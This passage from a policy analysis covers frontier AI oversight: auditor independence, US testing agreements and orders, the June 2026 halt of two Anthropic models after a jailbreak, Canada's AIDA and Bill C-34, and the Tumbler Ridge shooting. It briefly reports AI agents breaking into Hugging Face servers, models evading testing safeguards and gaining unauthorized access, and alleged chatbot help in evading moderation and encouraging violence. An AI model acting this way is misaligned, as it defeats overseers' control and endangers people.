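Legislators facing a shortage of auditors may also be tempted to accept weak qualifications. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained in May that nothing in SB 315 would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who could conduct audits, and Curran became a chief co-sponsor. The final wording requires experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring specialists,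 which would increase the supply of auditors but would not guarantee that the specialists ran the audit.

Industry groups focus more on the lack of settled standards. TechNet, which represents technology companies, said Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", CNHI reports. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for a similar reason and warned that inconsistent audits would create distrust. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide how an auditor plans the work and gathers evidence but do not establish how much testing for biological weapons is enough.

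This objection is stronger against audits of whether a model is safe than against audits of whether a company kept its commitments. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a lab ran the tests it named, though this check also becomes subjective if the lab's framework is vague. Waiting for complete standards would delay even the simple checks. California's working groups could develop standards for the harder ones in the meantime.

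Paid auditors may also be lenient because the company chooses them and can choose someone else next year. Illinois prohibits payment that depends on the result, and California will apply the same rule to designated verification organizations. Neither rule stops a company from replacing a strict auditor when the contract ends. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, also earned large consulting fees from it.

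SB 315 bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other but does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether, for example, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic. AB 1405 is broader because it also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. The state could protect independence more strongly by assigning auditors and paying them from a charge on developers. Illinois will already collect fees from large developers to administer the act and could raise the money the same way, but all three laws leave the choice of auditor to the company being audited.

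A clean audit could protect a negligent company. The first version of SB 813 would have done this directly, but the final version does not, and Illinois leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place. Jurors and customers might still take a clean report as proof that a model is safe, even if the framework behind it was weak. An audit can also hurt a careless company, because a written warning that executives ignored would be powerful evidence against them. An injured person's access to that warning may depend on what the company redacted and what a court ordered it to hand over.

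### Canada's planned certification program

No Canadian law requires an audit of a frontier lab, though the country's 2023 voluntary code includes a promise of outside audits. The federal strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, proposes a Canada Trusted AI Certification program. FIPA's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* says the program would help consumers and businesses identify trustworthy products, but calls the strategy "light on timelines and details".

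The government believes people need clearer ways to tell which systems are safe and what standards apply, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. This is mainly a consumer protection aim. Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* lists the certification program separately from the government's plan to work with frontier companies on safety. The strategy does not mention a standalone AI law, according to CPA Ontario's *Canada's national AI strategy*, so there is no sign yet that certification would be compulsory.

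The law firm BCF expects certification to create a two-tier market for AI products. This would matter most to companies with cautious customers, so Cohere would have an obvious reason to apply. OpenAI would have less reason, because it already has many Canadian users without a certificate. The Canadian government could strengthen the incentive by buying only certified products.

Even then, a product certificate would probably not cover what a lab does with unreleased models, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. To oversee that work, Canada could require labs that want federal contracts to give the Canadian AI Safety Institute their full Illinois audit reports. The certification program would also need protection from political pressure, because the government's planned stake in Cohere would give it an interest in the company's products passing.

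## Testing before release, licensing and the power to stop a model

An auditor checks whether a lab kept its promises, usually after the fact. A government can also test a model before release or decide whether the lab may release it. As of early December 2026, no law in Canada or the United States appears to require a frontier lab to submit a model for government testing or get approval before releasing it. In June, however, a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from nearly all customers for more than two weeks.

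### Five options, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on March 1 and wants to release it on March 31. Its duties that month depend on which option the legislature has chosen.

| Option | What the lab must do in March | May it release on March 31? | Closest real measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Share the model only if it has agreed to | Yes, whatever the tests find | CAISI's agreements, in effect |
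| Compulsory testing | Give officials the model and the records they request | Yes, if it has cooperated | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, pending |
| Licence | Apply for approval and wait | Only with approval | None written for frontier models |
| Order to halt | Nothing until an order arrives, then stop | Yes, unless officials forbid it | Order against two Anthropic models, June 2026, since lifted |
| Prohibition | Destroy or surrender the model, which it should not have trained | No | Proposed treaty against superintelligence |

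Requiring a model to pass a test before release is in effect licensing. Licensing differs from a power to halt a model mostly in who bears the consequences when the regulator is slow. A lab that needs a licence has to wait for a decision, while a lab subject only to a halt power can release the model in the meantime and leave the public exposed to the risk.

A licence to train would apply before March 1, since the lab would need approval before starting the training run. A licence to release would leave the lab free to train the model and use it internally.

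An order to halt also works only if the lab can comply. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The switch would help with a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it would do little once the company had published the weights, because anyone could keep a copy and remove the switch.

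### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta is not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier lab now takes part.

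The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Labs often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what the model can do instead of how reliably it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

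That number is little help in judging how thorough the evaluations were or whether they changed any lab's plans. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. NIST describes the improvements labs make in response to testing as voluntary. CAISI cannot compel a lab to submit a model, and it cannot block a release if the results are bad.

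CAISI also had no permanent legal standing as of May, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked at or with a lab, so excluding them would leave CAISI with few candidates.

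### From the 2023 order to the 2026 order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 came closer to imposing a legal duty. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The company had to describe its training plans, who held the model weights, how it protected them and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

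Companies had to report, but they did not have to pass a test or wait for an answer before releasing a model. Officials would still have learned of a large training run while it was under way. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Trump's own order, number 14409, followed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.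 An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

In the March example, a lab that joined the program could offer its model on March 1 and give it to trusted partners on March 31 even if the NSA had found something alarming. TechTarget points out that companies with federal contracts may feel obliged to take part anyway.

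The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

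Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed test of hacking skills could serve as a guide for hackers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, carry out the assessments while agencies keep the final decision. The Congressional Research Service says the program will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

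### Compulsory testing under the Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program. The department already runs national laboratories that do classified nuclear weapons work.

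The bill covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in commerce. It has no revenue test, so a start-up would have the same duties as Google. A developer would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over its code, training data, model weights and details of how it built the system. The department would run classified tests, attack the model as a skilled adversary would, and give the developer a formal report on the risks it found.

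The bill prohibits a developer from deploying a covered system unless it meets these duties. A developer that cooperates can deploy its system despite a bad test result, and the bill does not require it to wait for the department's report. In the March example, a lab that had supplied everything the department asked for could release its model on March 31 even if testers had found that it could help build a weapon.

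"Deploy" means giving someone outside the company access to the model, including by publishing the weights. The duty to cooperate starts earlier, when a company takes steps towards a training run. If the bill had been law in June 2026, and the model in OpenAI's hacking tests had been above the compute threshold, the department could have demanded information about the model before the Hugging Face attack, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

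The penalty is at least US$1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit. A lab that released a model without cooperating would owe at least US$30 million after 30 days, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at US$1 million per violation. The minimum for a full year, US$365 million, is about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue but nearly three-quarters of annual revenue for a company that takes in US$500 million. The bill would therefore deter smaller developers far more than the largest ones, unless courts set penalties well above the minimum.

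Its list of what testers should look for is broad. An "adverse AI incident" includes any loss of control, which covers a system behaving contrary to its instructions, as nearly every chatbot occasionally does. The definition also includes a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test can measure. The department would have to set its own priorities, and a future energy secretary could choose different ones.

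The sponsors intended the program partly to gather evidence for a stronger law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing hardware. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

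Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty for withholding information, and notes that the bill provides no new funding. Without more money, the department would have to divert staff from other work or compete for scarce specialists with labs that pay far more. Superficial testing could give Congress poor evidence for the permanent system, although slow testing would not delay a release under this bill.

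The bill appears to have gone no further than the Senate Commerce Committee. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 asking for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the November election. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

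### How Washington stopped two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for the export, re-export or domestic transfer of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order barred access by any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. In practice, the licence requirement worked as an order to halt. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported.

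The government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable, the version of Mythos meant for the public. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government said the jailbreak gave Fable capabilities close to those of Mythos, which can exploit software flaws unusually fast. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

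The department let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. No legislature voted on these conditions, which look like the start of a licensing arrangement for one company.

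The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. A model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a regulated item, but the essay points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or items. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not readily check its reasoning. Because Anthropic complied and the department soon lifted the controls, the episode left no court ruling for the next company to rely on.

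Canadians also had no say in the decision, which was made in Washington on evidence that Canadian officials had no legal right to see. Every Canadian customer lost access as a result.

At about the same time, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

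*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes September talks on such a process among Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar. Under their proposal, the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products. Negotiators were also considering letting the government block the release of models it deemed unsafe and letting companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

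They had not settled how the courts would be involved. If the government has to persuade a judge first, a lab could release a dangerous model before the hearing. If the order takes effect at once and the lab has to sue, an official's mistake could cost the lab weeks of sales. A short emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it would limit both risks.

Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but the majorities are too small to override a veto. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since published a roadmap that includes giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

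### What Canada can test

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024, studies the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. It received C$50 million in the national AI strategy of June 2026, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Global News (2026) reported that AI minister Evan Solomon announced another C$2 million on December 3 for research on cyber defence, including how to secure AI agents and detect attacks earlier. The announcement came days after the government disclosed an apparent attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organizations.

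No Canadian statute lets the institute demand a model, compel a test or block a release, so even Cohere has no legal duty to submit a model. The institute depends on labs agreeing to share their models and on foreign testing bodies agreeing to share their results.

Canada's government has committed C$150 million to building safer AI, in work led by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). That is nearly three times the C$52 million for its testing institute. Other developers may adopt Bengio's approach if it works, but it gives Canada no new information about the models Canadians already use.

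### The international route

Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board" in September 2026, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Solomon said the new board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. When asked on December 3 whether the board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

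The Financial Stability Board makes recommendations, which its members' own regulators carry out if they choose. It cannot give orders to a bank. A similar board for AI could agree on common tests and share results, which would help a country with a small testing body. Stopping a release would still require a national government with the legal power to do it, and Canada has not given itself that power.

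On September 22, during the UN General Assembly, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, Finland, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement. They said that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution", wording that commits the signatories to very little. The institution could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds.

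The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Without American participation, an international body would have no reliable access to most frontier labs before they release a model. Its members could still jointly refuse to admit untested models to their markets. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has offered to work with Canada and Britain on evaluating models. A shared refusal that included Europe would matter much more to a lab than a refusal by Canada alone.

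More than 30 Canadian lawmakers reportedly support a campaign for a treaty banning superintelligence, which broadly means AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. Their support does not commit the government, because cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty. A legislature would also have to pass any law needed to apply the treaty to companies.

Such a treaty would need a definition that an inspector could apply. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to match or exceed people in most areas, and partly by its potential to modify itself in ways that could evade human control. Nobody can measure either quality in a model that does not exist yet, so a ban on training would probably have to rely on a proxy such as computing power. Inspectors could at least look for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

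### Whether governments should be able to stop a release

The best reason to act before release is that some harms cannot be repaired. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, a court could later order the lab to pay damages, but these might exceed everything the company owned and would not bring anyone back. Nor can a lab recall a model's weights once it has published them. Fines and lawsuits work reasonably well for harms that a company can pay for and survive, but much less well for irreversible ones. This argument supports early intervention against a small class of extreme dangers, but does not justify requiring a licence for every new chatbot.

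Critics reply that the tests are too unreliable to decide such cases. A test can miss dangers that appear only in real use, and it can raise a false alarm. In the Fable case, the government and the company looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it mattered. An official licence could also give customers false confidence. But labs rely on similar tests when they decide for themselves, so leaving the decision to them would not solve the problem. The unreliability of the tests gives the government reason to publish its criteria where it safely can and to treat a clean result as weak evidence of safety.

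Delaying a release also has drawbacks, including some for safety. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to selected partners so that they could secure critical software, and withholding such a model from hospitals or utilities leaves flaws in their software unrepaired for longer. But delay can also help defenders. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected. A fixed deadline for the regulator would limit the delay, but a deadline that is too short would make the test a formality.

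Some critics suspect the leading labs of trying to hold back competitors. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". French finance minister Roland Lescure said that calls to slow down came from the companies in the lead. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Gomez competes with these labs and France has its own developer in Mistral. But they are right that a large company can more easily afford a compliance department and a month's delay. Public funding for the tests would reduce that burden without exempting small developers.

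Opponents also warn that development would move abroad. Johnson, the House speaker, said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. A company could avoid needing a licence to train a model by moving its data centres abroad. A licence to release can apply to anyone who sells in the country, so a company that moved would still need one to keep its American customers. But American regulators could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights, and people in the United States could then download the model. Canada would face this problem with almost every model. If it alone blocked a release, Canadians could not buy the product, but an attacker in another country could still use it against them.

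A government could also misuse the power against a company it disliked. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports. Three months later, another department issued the order that took Anthropic's models offline. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced that order, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the government did not publish the order. A statute could require the government to give written reasons, with a classified version for the judge, and require the court to rule within days.

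## Canada's federal bills, from AIDA to Bill C-34

Canada's government cannot order a lab to withdraw a dangerous model. In 2022 it proposed a similar power in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have let a minister order a company to stop using an AI system that threatened imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 without a final vote. Bill C-34, now before Parliament, is much narrower and covers only chatbots that the public can use and the harm they may do in conversation.

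### What AIDA would have required

AIDA was one of three acts in Bill C-27, which the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced in June 2022. The other two would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal for privacy cases. AIDA applied to companies that designed, developed, offered or ran AI systems in the course of interprovincial or international trade. Most of its duties concerned "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

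- identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results;
- monitor whether its safeguards worked, and keep records;
- publish a plain-language description of the system;
- tell the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to.

The minister could have demanded a company's records and ordered an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a system if its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. A company convicted of breaching the main duties would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum would have risen to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the worst conduct, such as releasing a system that the company knew was likely to cause serious harm and that then did.

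However, the bill left the definition of a high-impact system to regulations, which the government expected to take at least two years after the bill passed. MPs were therefore considering fines that could reach billions of dollars for the largest companies without knowing which products the law would cover.

AIDA also defined harm narrowly, as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Under that definition, an AI agent that broke into a company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, might have caused no "harm" unless an individual also suffered a loss.

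### The amendments and the bill's death

ChatGPT appeared five months after AIDA, whose original text had no rules specifically for general-purpose systems. Champagne told the House industry committee in October 2023 that he would amend the bill, and he sent the wording in late November. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact system, including systems for making hiring decisions, identifying people by their bodies or faces, and moderating social media.

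They also would have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess possible adverse effects before making a system available, take steps to reduce the risks and test whether those steps worked. Developers would also have had to ensure that people could identify text, images and audio the system had produced. The definition of a general-purpose system had no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company with such a model could have had the same duties as OpenAI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later avoided that problem by applying most duties only to companies with large revenues.

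The amendments answered the objection that nobody could tell what the bill covered, but they worsened concerns about consultation. Critics had already complained that the government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. Now witnesses had to comment on a bill that the minister was substantially rewriting during the hearings.

Critics also objected that the innovation minister, whose job includes promoting the Canadian AI industry, would enforce the law, with help from a commissioner chosen from the minister's department. Civil society groups wanted an independent regulator, and they objected that the bill exempted federal government institutions and ignored harm to groups or to society as a whole. Technology companies argued that the bill was too vague and treated low-risk uses as dangerous. Some supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, still wanted Parliament to pass it quickly,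 because regulations could fill in the details and AI was developing faster than the committee was reviewing the bill.

The committee began voting on Bill C-27 clause by clause in spring 2024. It started with the privacy part, stalled there and never reached AIDA. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill.

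The privacy reform died with AIDA. The reform would have let the privacy commissioner issue binding orders, which would have mattered to labs because they train models on large amounts of personal information. Under the existing law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the commissioner investigates complaints and makes recommendations, but must go to the Federal Court to compel a company to act.

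### Online harms and the new strategy

Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act of February 2024, was the other predecessor of Bill C-34. It would have imposed a "duty to act responsibly" on social media companies and created a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. It did not cover private conversations with a chatbot, because it defined social media as services for communication between users. The bill also included tougher penalties for hate crimes, which drew so much opposition that the government proposed splitting the bill in two in December 2024. The bill died a month later when Parliament was prorogued.

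The new government did not revive AIDA. AI minister Evan Solomon said in June 2025 that the government would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. The government's June 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, does not mention a standalone AI law. Frontier developers still have no general federal duty to publish a safety framework, report a loss of control or accept an audit.

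In the same month, however, the government introduced a bill with binding duties for chatbot companies. It justified the bill by arguing that existing laws respond to harm after it happens, while very little requires online services to prevent it (Government of Canada, 2026). By then, a mass shooting in British Columbia had made chatbots an urgent political issue.

### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI knew and did

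On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She was found dead in the school.

OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025. After the shooting, the company confirmed that staff had considered referring the account to police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon on February 26 that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then decided whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to contact police. They banned it but, according to the letter, did not find "credible and imminent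 planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to police. O'Leary did not describe what the account contained.

Two days before the letter, Solomon and three other ministers had met OpenAI and asked what it would change. The company promised to:

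- keep strengthening its criteria for police referrals, working with the Canadian government and experts;
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- direct distressed users to help in their own country or region;
- improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier, because a user might pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the newer criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether OpenAI had reviewed again the accounts it had already banned.

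These promises are voluntary and have no deadlines, and the letter names no outside body to check them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police, DW reported. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### What later reporting alleges

In September 2026, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) alleged that the shooter had used the second account for about eight months to discuss violence and weapons, and that ChatGPT had helped her avoid the company's moderation systems. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), a further article on November 19 alleged that the chatbot had praised a weapon component and offered help with it.

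The September article relies on three sources with knowledge of the matter and on chat material the reporter reviewed. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not name its sources. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI in a separate dispute. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions, and it denies the allegations in lawsuits by victims and their families. Canadian authorities were still investigating the shooting when the September article appeared.

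OpenAI has confirmed the existence of both accounts, the ban and the decision not to call police. The claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter remain allegations, though they are based partly on documents. Nobody has established whether a police referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. To prevent it, police would have had to identify the shooter, assess the danger she posed and find lawful grounds to act.

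### Which chatbots Bill C-34 would cover

Bill C-34 would enact a Digital Safety Act with duties for social media companies, chatbot operators and some other online services. Its plan to keep children under 16 off social media has attracted the most attention, but the chatbot duties would protect users of any age. One stated purpose of the bill is to reduce the risk of harm chatbots pose to their users "and other persons", which would include the victims of a user's violence.

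Sookman (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-34*, reproduces the definition of a chatbot service. It is an AI system that meets all five of these conditions:

- it communicates over the internet;
- it is available on a website or through an application that is publicly accessible in Canada;
- it holds conversations with users in ordinary language, giving human-like responses that adapt to what they write;
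- people could use it, over several exchanges or sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy;
- its developer or operator has not fully determined its responses in advance.

The fourth condition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company could not escape the law by marketing its product as an office assistant. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a personal blog post by arcanistzed, concludes that the definition probably covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition may miss an AI toy that a child talks to directly, because the child uses a device instead of a website or application. That seems an odd omission in a bill meant largely to protect children.

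The duties apply only to "regulated" services, so a chatbot that meets the definition is not necessarily covered. The government will decide by regulation which chatbots are. It could exempt small operators or cover only the most popular products without a vote in Parliament.

### The duty to act responsibly

Bill C-34's "duty to act responsibly" is narrower than a general duty of care, which would require a company to take adequate steps against any foreseeable harm. In the text that Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces, a chatbot operator meets the duty by complying with a specific list of sections and with the regulator's orders. The operator has no duty to deal with a danger outside that list until a regulation or an order adds such a duty.

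Two duties on the list concern what a chatbot communicates and how it behaves. The operator must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content, a term with seven categories:

- intimate images shared without consent;
- material that sexually victimizes a child;
- material that induces a child to self-harm;
- material used to bully a child;
- content that foments hatred;
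- content that incites violence;
- terrorism or violent extremism content.

The operator must also reduce the risk that the chatbot will pretend to be human, pose as a doctor or other licensed professional whose advice a user might rely on, or encourage suicide or serious violence. The operator must guard against manipulative techniques that build the kind of emotional attachment that may lead users to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality. Regulations can add other behaviours to this list.

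The crisis duty is stricter. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The operator's measures must then make the chatbot immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable, currently available crisis service where they can interact with a human. This clause omits the word "adequate", so a regulator could argue that a single missed case is a breach. But it does not specify how long the interruption must last, so a company might let the user resume after showing a helpline number.

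Companies must also publish guidelines explaining their safeguards, let users flag failures, and provide a contact person for complaints. These tools work best when a user wants help. Someone planning violence with a chatbot has no reason to report the conversation, and usually nobody else can see it.

### Safety plans, the commission and penalties

Every regulated operator must submit a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. A social media plan must include the operator's own assessment of the risks, the measures it takes and its evidence that they work. It must also describe the staff and other resources devoted to this work and summarize any research the operator has done on harms. The published version can leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. Freezenet reports that the requirements for chatbot plans appear to be copied from those for social media.

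A digital safety plan would show how many flags a company received and how it handled them, which would help a regulator notice that a chatbot was failing ordinary users in practice. By contrast, the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires mainly explain how a frontier developer plans to handle rare catastrophes.

A new Digital Safety Commission would assess the plans, audit compliance, issue orders and impose penalties, according to the government description reported in Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. Sookman writes that the maximum penalty is the greater of C$10 million and 3 per cent of global revenue. The percentage is half that in Bill C-63, and the formula is the same one AIDA used for its main duties. AIDA's fines required a criminal conviction, but the commission could impose penalties itself, which is usually faster and easier.

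Three per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue is about US$10.5 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of US$1 million per violation. The C$10 million figure would apply to companies with less than about C$333 million in revenue, and could ruin a small one. When judging whether a social media operator's measures are adequate, the commission must consider the operator's size and its technical and financial capacity, which should reduce the effect on smaller companies.

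### What the bill would have changed at Tumbler Ridge

If Bill C-34 had been in force in June 2025, with regulations covering ChatGPT, the chatbot would have had to interrupt the user and direct her to a crisis service if she expressed an intention to kill someone. If she had presented the violence as fiction, OpenAI could have argued that she had expressed no such intention, so the crisis duty did not apply. The duties concerning the chatbot's own conduct would still have applied. If the Mother Jones allegations are accurate, the commission could have asked why OpenAI's safeguards did not stop ChatGPT from encouraging violence, and could have penalized the company if those safeguards were inadequate.

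The decision not to call police would probably have been lawful under the bill as introduced, because its chatbot duties do not appear to include notifying police. The crisis clause requires the company to direct the user to help, but not to warn anyone else. A social media operator's safety plan must describe "the criteria and processes, if any" that the operator uses to decide when to notify police, and give the number of notifications, the agencies involved and the circumstances. If the chatbot plan includes the same item, OpenAI would have had to disclose its threshold of credible and imminent planning, and the commission could have questioned that threshold before the shooting. But a company with no criteria could comply by stating that it had none.

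The listed duties also do not expressly require a company to ban a dangerous user or stop one from opening a new account. A separate clause allows regulations to require further measures when a user expresses an intention to harm someone. The government might use this clause to require reports to police, but it has not committed to doing so.

The case for a duty to notify is that a company may be the only one to see a threat, and OpenAI's reviewers had seen this account. Federal privacy law already allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or to a government institution when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime someone is about to commit.

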